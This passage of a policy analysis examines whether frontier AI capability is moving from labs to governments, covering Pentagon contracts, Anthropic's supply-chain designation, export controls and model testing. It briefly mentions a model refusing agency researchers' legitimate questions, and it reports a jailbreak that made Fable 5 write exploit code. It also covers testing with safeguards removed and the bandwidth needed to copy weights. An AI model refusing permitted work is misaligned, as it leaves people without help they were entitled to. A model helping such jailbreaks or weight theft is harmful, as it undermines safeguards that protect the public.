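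The agency usually does not get the training code or the right to keep the weights or retrain the model. Federal procurement rules encourage this arrangement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies buy commercial software on the license the seller customarily offers the public, provided the license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Unless the seller agrees, agencies generally can't require it to provide technical information that other customers do not get or to grant extra rights to copy and modify the software.

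The Pentagon's supplement to these rules gives the government much broader rights in noncommercial software. If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights. If development used both public and private money, the government can use the software for any government purpose, normally for five years, after which its rights become unlimited. Labs build their frontier models with private money and sell them commercially, so these broader rights would usually cover only the additional tools that a contract paid for.

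| What the firm supplies | What the agency has the day after |
|---|---|
| Licensed use of the model | Nothing, unless the license continues |
| Hosting on a classified network | The network and its security approvals, but no right to run the model |
| The firm's engineers | Whatever its own staff learned from them |
| Custom tools and automated workflows | Often the tools themselves, which then need another model |
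| Weights, training code and the right to retrain | Nothing, because the firm normally does not sell them |

A contract could give an agency possession of the current model. Possession requires the weights, machines and staff, and the agency would also need a license that outlasts the contract and permission to modify the model. The parties could also place the weights in escrow with a third party, who would release them if the firm withdrew or went bankrupt. Some buyers of ordinary software already have such arrangements. A frontier lab would probably charge a great deal for these terms, because it would be handing over the product of an expensive training run and accepting a greater risk of a leak.

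### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to CDAO (2025), the awards would give the military the firms' "technology and talent" for developing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The announcement does not mention model weights or rights to retrain. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts for prototypes. Prototype agreements can fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate rights more freely, but a lab must still agree to hand over its weights.

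The government may spend much less than a contract's ceiling. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million per lab evenly over two years, each lab would receive $100 million a year. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025 and at $14 billion in February 2026, so the award was worth at most 2 percent of its revenue at first and about 0.7 percent by the time it fell out with the Pentagon. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling, by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. If a lab spent the entire $200 million on rented chips, it would cover less than half of the estimated $460 million cost of a training run the size of 2025's largest.

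The Pentagon added suppliers quickly in 2026. It reached an agreement on classified use with xAI in February and another with OpenAI at the end of that month. On May 1 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These cover networks for secret and more highly classified data and permit "lawful operational use," according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). More than 1.3 million department personnel had used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months.

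Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight agreements gives the military more than access. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in July that his department had given Congress and the public almost no detail about the terms. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) requested the full text of each agreement and asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. It also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

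Nvidia and Reflection may matter more to whether governments possess AI models than their place in the list suggests. Nvidia publishes the weights of its own models, and Reflection has said it wants to build open models at the frontier. An agency that runs a model with published weights can normally keep it after the supplier leaves, so the agency would possess that model, though not necessarily a frontier one.

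### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

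Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed partly about how much the law already forbids. Warren points out that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives. An "all lawful purposes" standard could therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. The Pentagon's best reply was that elected leaders and commanders answer for military operations, so they should decide what the armed forces do within the law. Otherwise, it argued, a supplier could veto an operation it disliked.

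In the last week of February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to accept. He threatened to cut the company off, declare it a supply-chain risk and use the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He signed the designation on March 3 under two statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

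The designation threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did, because it could stop other military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Officials had previously used the label for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though Adevărul notes that no court has awarded damages.

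### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, and the courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
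| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. The appeals court decided that the other designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It also ruled that the Pentagon had not followed a required procedure before acting, but that the error was harmless.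 The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

The appeals court's reasoning bears on what it means for a government to hold a model. The government had dropped its claim that, after the Pentagon deployed ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, Anthropic could still manipulate it. The majority upheld the supply chain risk designation anyway, because Anthropic had trained the model in ways that could restrict what the military did with it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also considered it relevant that the company could in theory supply updates. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later fixed, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

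On this view, an agency with a copy of the weights on its own machines could still depend on the firm, because someone else would have chosen what the model refuses. To end that dependence, the agency would also need the right to retrain the model and people who knew how. The objection is that the same reasoning would apply to any lab whose model can refuse a request, including the eight companies that signed in May. Anthropic differed from them mainly in refusing the Pentagon's terms.

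The ruling therefore considerably increases government control. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that officials could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. A lab with many customers among defense contractors would have to consider losing them before it insisted on a limit. But excluding a lab does not give the government its weights or researchers, and Anthropic kept its limits despite the designation.

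Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a firm forecast.

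### What the Pentagon lost, and how fast it replaced it

The Pentagon had agreements for alternatives to Claude almost immediately. It reached one with xAI a few days before the deadline expired, OpenAI announced its own the day after the deadline, and eight agreements followed nine weeks later, on May 1. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, whose military software used Claude, said that swapping one model for another was simple.

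Removing Claude took much longer than signing new agreements. The Pentagon's final deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic was September 30, according to Mondaq, nearly seven months after Hegseth signed the designation. In the meantime, after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Freedom Bunker reposts other outlets' news, so it is a weak source for the details. But some delay is to be expected, because a new model needs security approval, and staff have to test it and rewrite instructions and agents they had adjusted to the old one.

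Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in the same report that by November 20 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for "war activities" and for its supply chain. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits the company had defended in February.

Nothing in the public record suggests that the Pentagon kept a copy of Claude it could keep running, or that it could have built a replacement itself. It kept its classified networks, test results, trained users and probably some of the software built around the model. These made it easier to bring in other companies' models, so the Pentagon became less dependent on Anthropic but still depended on frontier labs.

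The episode is an imperfect test because the Pentagon ended the relationship. Anthropic had refused new terms but was willing to keep supplying Claude under the old ones, and the Pentagon had months to arrange substitutes. If a firm cut off service overnight, that would be a more severe test, particularly if other labs did the same.

### The directive of June 5

Trump tried to prevent that kind of interruption in a directive to the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their missions depend on. They must also ensure that no one can prevent its use, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

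How much control shifts to the state depends on the means agencies choose. If a lab breaks a contractual promise not to switch off its model, the agency has a legal claim but no working model until the lab restores it. To remove the lab's ability to interrupt service, the agency would need to possess the current model, at least for the duration of its license.

The directive also tells agency heads to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as testing, threat intelligence and critical missions, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements. The directive also orders an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, so the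 limits of "lawful use" could change during a contract.

The directive also allows agencies to customize commercial models themselves, or to develop AI internally if no commercial product meets their security or mission needs. It requires them to share models across classified networks, hire technical staff under special pay rules, recruit a reserve of outside experts, and plan secure computing facilities. An agency that did all of this could run and adapt models much more independently than the Pentagon could in February. But the general policy is still to make the labs' newest models available quickly and from several suppliers, so the directive treats internal development as an exception.

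### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, was using Claude Mythos Preview by April despite the blacklist, two sources told Axios. Several other outlets later reported NSA use of Mythos models from their own sources, so the basic fact is fairly secure. The agency's needs for cyber operations evidently outweighed the department's objections to the supplier.

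Claims about what the NSA did with the model are less certain. In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt Mythos and help staff use it for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* both repeat that report, so neither independently confirms it. According to TechSpot, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The Decoder reports that the NSA's work was exempt from the Pentagon's ban.

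Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defense editor later wrote that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood an authorized security test of internal networks. Neither account is evidence that the NSA could have built such a model.

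In June, two weeks after the directive, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributes this to the administration's own restrictions on exporting Anthropic's models. The agency's security testers reportedly also lost access to Mythos, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

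These analysts' loss of access is stronger evidence against possession than the Pentagon's slow withdrawal from Claude. If they had held Mythos 5 on NSA machines with a right to keep using it, a restriction on Anthropic's exports would not by itself have cut them off. One of Defense One's sources said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The agency may have had its own copy, which would be limited possession of an aging model, or an older contract may still have been running. No public evidence shows which was the case.

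Civilian agencies can also keep useful results without keeping the model. The cybersecurity agency CISA used Mythos to search government code for flaws, and two sources said it had found many, according to *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a July Reuters report published by NDTV. If programmers fix those flaws, the fixes will remain after access ends, but the agency would need Mythos or something as good to examine next year's code equally well.

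### Whether contracts build skill or reliance

People who think contracts move capability toward the state can point to what officials learn from them. Security staff learn to run large models on isolated networks, analysts learn where the models fail, and procurement officers learn which contract terms matter. Engineers working inside an agency pass on practical knowledge that a manual would not contain. If the government later obtained a model's weights, these people could use them quickly, while an agency without that experience might take a year.

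Governments and firms also depend on each other. The firms gain experience with military problems, introductions to allied governments and access to defense contractors, an enormous market. The designation worried Anthropic because it threatened that access, even though the contract itself was a tiny part of the company's revenue. A government that can threaten a lab's access to this market has more influence over the lab than its direct spending would give it.

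The counterargument is that the state mostly learns to be a better customer. Hosting, testing and adapting a model gives an agency valuable skills, but teaches it little about choosing training data or running the experiments that lead to the next model. The firm's engineers keep that knowledge and leave when the contract ends. An agency that has built its daily work around AI agents also finds it harder to stop using them. The NSA's continued use of Mythos during the blacklist suggests how strong this dependence can become.

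Having eight suppliers weakens any one firm's power to refuse, as the Pentagon showed by replacing Claude. It protects the government much less when only one lab has a capability, as was apparently the case with Mythos in April. Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment," according to Freedom Bunker. Having many suppliers would also fail to protect the government if several labs adopted the same limits, though the May 1 agreements suggest that competition for government work discourages this.

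The evidence so far suggests that contracts have improved the American government's ability to use frontier models, and perhaps to run them, but have done very little for its ability to build one. That could change if agencies used the experience to hire their own researchers and prepare their own training runs. Otherwise, they will still need the firms for each new model.

### Where this signpost stands

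Contracts for frontier models on classified networks are now at "routine" on the five-step scale, the highest step they have reached. They are weak evidence of whether states will come to hold the capability, because governments would buy the best available models whether or not a shift to states were underway. If such contracts were 99 percent likely with a shift and 95 percent likely without one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.04, which would barely change the 10 percent starting probability.

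The next development to watch is the contract language that carries out the June 5 directive. A clause that only forbids a lab to interrupt service would not change the grade. If the Pentagon obtained weights that it could keep and modify after a contract ended, it would possess that lab's current model, and the likelihood ratio would be well above 1. But the signpost would reach "substituting" only if the government could also train the model's successor.

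## Export controls on model weights and on access to models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two of Anthropic's models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. Export law can apply to a firm's dealings with every foreign customer, including those inside the United States, whereas the procurement law that the Pentagon used in its dispute with Anthropic governs a firm's dealings with the military and its contractors.

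### How export law reaches software

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each entry on the bureau's control list has a number and describes a kind of item. A firm generally needs a license to send a listed item to a country covered by the entry. The regulations apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

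Technology in this sense is information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so emailing a technical drawing abroad can be an export. Sharing information within the United States can also be an export. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply if the colleague is an American citizen or permanent resident.

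The bureau can also notify a single firm by letter that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

Until 2026, the bureau did not consider a company to be exporting software if foreigners could use a program on its American server but could not download it or obtain its code, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most people use frontier models this way, so export law seemed able to cover the transfer of weights but not ordinary access to a model.

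### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control exports of model weights in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 reporting order. The hypothetical government machine with 100,000 chips described earlier would perform that many operations in about 13 days.

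The license requirement applied worldwide, but an exception let labs send these weights to eligible firms in listed allied countries without a license. The bureau would review every application with a presumption of denial (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained them on advanced chips made with American technology. The bureau accepted that American firms might have to store models overseas to serve foreign customers, but it wanted them to do so only under strict security.

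According to King & Spalding, open-weight models and closed models below the threshold were exempt. The exemption for open weights was practical, because a license requirement can do little to control a file that anyone can download. But it left a large gap, since a lab that would have needed permission to send secret weights to a firm in a country off the allied list could have published equally capable weights without permission, making them available to every foreign army.

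Firms had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with other countries. The bureau formally removed entry 4E091 only in November 2026, and no lab ever had to obtain a license under it.

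### June 12 to July 1, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

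At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to text quoted by Bloomberg and reposted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It also threatened criminal charges, according to a PYMNTS headline, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

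Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

Anthropic objected publicly the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

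Anthropic later reported tests supporting its claim about the jailbreak. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the result because the decision was costing it money, but the tests are specific enough that an outsider with the Amazon report could repeat them.

The government's account is less detailed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said no interagency review had taken place and the law did not require one. Even if Anthropic is right that this jailbreak was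 trivial, the department could still have had a reason to worry. A simple bypass found within three days of release might suggest that better ones would follow, and Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

On June 26 a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required government approval of the model.

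Anthropic made one technical concession by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research. Some of this continued testing work that had begun nearly two years earlier. According to *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report in the minor outlet The AZB, Lutnick's letter reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

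### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. The other ground is a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. It is an awkward basis for the order, which would also have required a license to serve a hospital in Canada.

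Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a model is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau has said that potential access to technology alone does not count. Someone who prompts Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its code. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

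The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But distillation resembles working backward from object code, which the rule does not treat as a release. Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a listed item. That argument might work for detailed instructions on building a controlled device, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such item.

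There are arguments for the government's position. In Lawfare, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain designation. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials feared that foreigners could unlock a dangerous ability, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

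These points justify controls on transferring the weights more clearly than controls on answering questions. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote access to controlled items. This suggests that the bureau doubted its existing authority. The bill has not become law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had much chance to test its theory.

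### What a veto gives a government

The directive showed that the American government could, in one evening, stop a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The Pentagon had needed nearly seven months to remove Claude from its own work. Stopping Fable 5 was faster because Anthropic could turn it off centrally and complied, so officials did not need access to any servers.

For the same reason, they gained no ability to run the model. No published term of the settlement gave the government the weights, and some analysts at the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 while the controls applied. If Anthropic had left the models off after June 30, the Commerce Department could not have turned them back on.

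A veto over release is arguably the capability that matters. A model does most of its good and harm through its users, and a government that chooses the users can keep the model from enemies, supply it to friends and deny the lab its income. The government can also use a veto to obtain other things. Anthropic got its models back after offering more early access, staff time and compute, all of which help officials understand frontier systems. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for pre-release review. A lab with an expensive new model may therefore concede a lot to officials without receiving a letter.

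This is a strong argument about control over the market, but it leaves out how labs use their own models. The directive did not forbid Anthropic's American staff to use Fable 5, so they could have kept using it to write code and run experiments for its successor. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lab will get much of a new model's value before any customer sees it. A veto also doesn't help the US government match a rival. If a Chinese lab built a better model for cyber operations, the government could block every American release and still have no model of its own to use in response.

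### Foreign governments and open models

The directive showed foreign governments how quickly American officials could interrupt a service they used. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the effects to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

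Allies also had to wait longer than Americans. The June 26 approval covered American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, with the controls lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government thus kept some influence over who received the model after the formal restriction ended.

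A ministry can avoid this particular danger by running an open model on its own machines, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it would lose little by switching for some work. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit. But those tasks were fairly simple, so the result does not show that Kimi could replace Mythos 5 for difficult security work.

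The directive probably increased foreign demand for open models, although 18 days is too short for a large institution to replace a system it depends on. A more realistic response would be to keep an open model as a backup while continuing to pay for the best closed one. That would reduce the American government's power to disrupt foreign users. Other states would also possess models of their own, though behind the frontier, and might come to depend on Chinese developers for updates.

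### Theft of weights

A government could also get a closed frontier model by stealing its weights. The theft would not change the government's laws, contracts or disputes with firms, so none of the signposts based on them would show it.

Copying a model's weights need not take long. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would be a 2-terabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about four and a half hours. Sixteen Nvidia B200 chips have enough memory to run a copy. Getting past the lab's security would be much harder. Serving thousands of users would also be much harder, but an intelligence agency might need only a few copies.

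Officials have documented the risk of model theft more clearly than actual thefts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's assessment in the Diffusion Rule is reasonable, but it does not identify a thief or a stolen model. The bureau warned that exporting advanced models increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted organization in an allied country, and that this risk might be greatest for the newest and largest models. It considered weights especially valuable because outsiders can often find a model's design in public documents or work it out, which may be much easier than training new weights.

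Labs have made more specific accusations about distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by systematically questioning them. If so, those labs obtained training material but not Claude's weights, and a private lab's copying would not by itself give its government a model. Wiblin's suspicion, mentioned earlier, that China is stealing American weights goes well beyond these accusations and is unsupported.

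If a lab's weights are stored on a government's classified machines, officials might be able to copy them without breaking in, even though the license forbids it. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this, but a copy would give the state possession of the model while the contract still appeared to provide only ordinary access.

The absence of news is weak evidence against theft. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some state has stolen frontier weights, and that only one theft in five would become public within a year. A year without a report should lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. An indictment or a lab's account of an intrusion would be much more informative. A sudden improvement in a state's cyber operations would be harder to interpret, because better domestic models or better hackers could also explain it.

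Repeated theft could also help a state for longer than a single seizure would. A state that stole each new model would stay fairly close to the frontier without learning to build its own. It would still depend on the victim to keep making progress and keep failing at security, so it would not have reached "substituting" on the five-step scale.

### After the November rule

On November 19, 2026, the bureau put into effect an interim rule extending export controls to remote use of chips. The rule targets firms based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. These firms were not allowed to import certain chips but could previously rent them in third countries.

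| Measure | What requires a license | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Sending closed weights above the 10²⁶ threshold to any country, except to eligible firms in listed allied countries | The government never enforced the control on weights and removed it in November 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Giving any foreign person Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even by remote access | The department lifted it after 18 days |
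| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Supplying or using advanced chips for data centers that give firms from the embargoed countries more than a set amount of compute | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 is rated at 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. That is far too few for a frontier training run, but they could run twenty copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. The rule would therefore do little to stop a thief who needed only a few copies.

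The November rule does not directly restrict access to AI models. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from the bureau's old position that providing computing capacity was not an export, and adds another power to issue "is informed" letters. A future administration could cite the rule as a precedent for restricting remote access to models. Because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a court might still reject both the rule and any such restriction on models.

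The grade for controls on access to models reached "used once" in June 2026 and is now "threatened," because officials have said they could use the power again. The grade for controls on weights reached "threatened" with the Diffusion Rule and is now "latent." Theft is not graded because outsiders cannot tell how far any state has gone. The June directive is modest evidence of a shift in capability from firms to states. If such an order was 80 percent likely by the end of 2028 with a shift and 50 percent likely without one, it would raise the probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 15 percent.

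The next thing to watch is what the bureau does after comments close on January 19. If it extended the rule to models, or added a new control-list entry for them, it could begin to routinely use a power it has used against one firm. Either change would still control only the distribution of models, but a license requiring the lab to deposit a usable copy of its weights with the government would be much stronger evidence that the state was preparing to run the model itself.

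## Government review of models before and after release

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had reviewed Fable 5, but no American law provides for that kind of review. "Review" can mean that a government has a right to be told about a model, to test it, or to refuse its release. Being told gives officials visibility and testing adds temporary access to the model, but only the right to refuse release gives them control.

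If a lab finished a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, officials with a right to be informed would read the lab's own test results. If they could also test the model, they might try the attack in a simulation and find that the lab had underestimated the danger. The lab could still release the model unless officials also had the power to stop it.

### What an evaluator needs

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its agreements with labs, CAISI evaluates models before and after release. Developers may give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A public model often refuses to write an exploit, so testing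 it measures its refusals as much as its ability. With the safeguards off, evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who stole or jailbroke it.

Evaluators need considerable skill to use this access. They have to design realistic tasks, write software that lets the model use tools, and run each task many times. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, evaluators who run it 20 times will miss the ability about two times in three. They need about 150 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent. For biological or nuclear tasks, evaluators also need experts with classified knowledge to judge the answers.

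OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving CAISI permanent legal status, more money, competitive pay, experts and data from the security agencies, and classified compute. It would make testing compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which implies that CAISI does not have them yet. OpenAI has an interest in delaying compulsory testing, but its list of what CAISI needs is plausible.

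Even a skilled tester who sees a model for a few weeks learns little about how the lab trained it or uses it internally. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab for a long period, could learn much more. In September, according to the news agency ANI, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation, according to the newsletter thezvi. These evaluators would come from third parties, and they would resemble the nuclear regulator's resident inspectors only if the law gave the government a right to place them and receive their findings.

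### The order of June 2

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reached its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research. All five companies agreed voluntarily.

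By then the White House was planning a broader measure. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign a milder version, with a 90-day review window, on May 21, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called Trump to argue that the window would slow American labs against China. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days for review.

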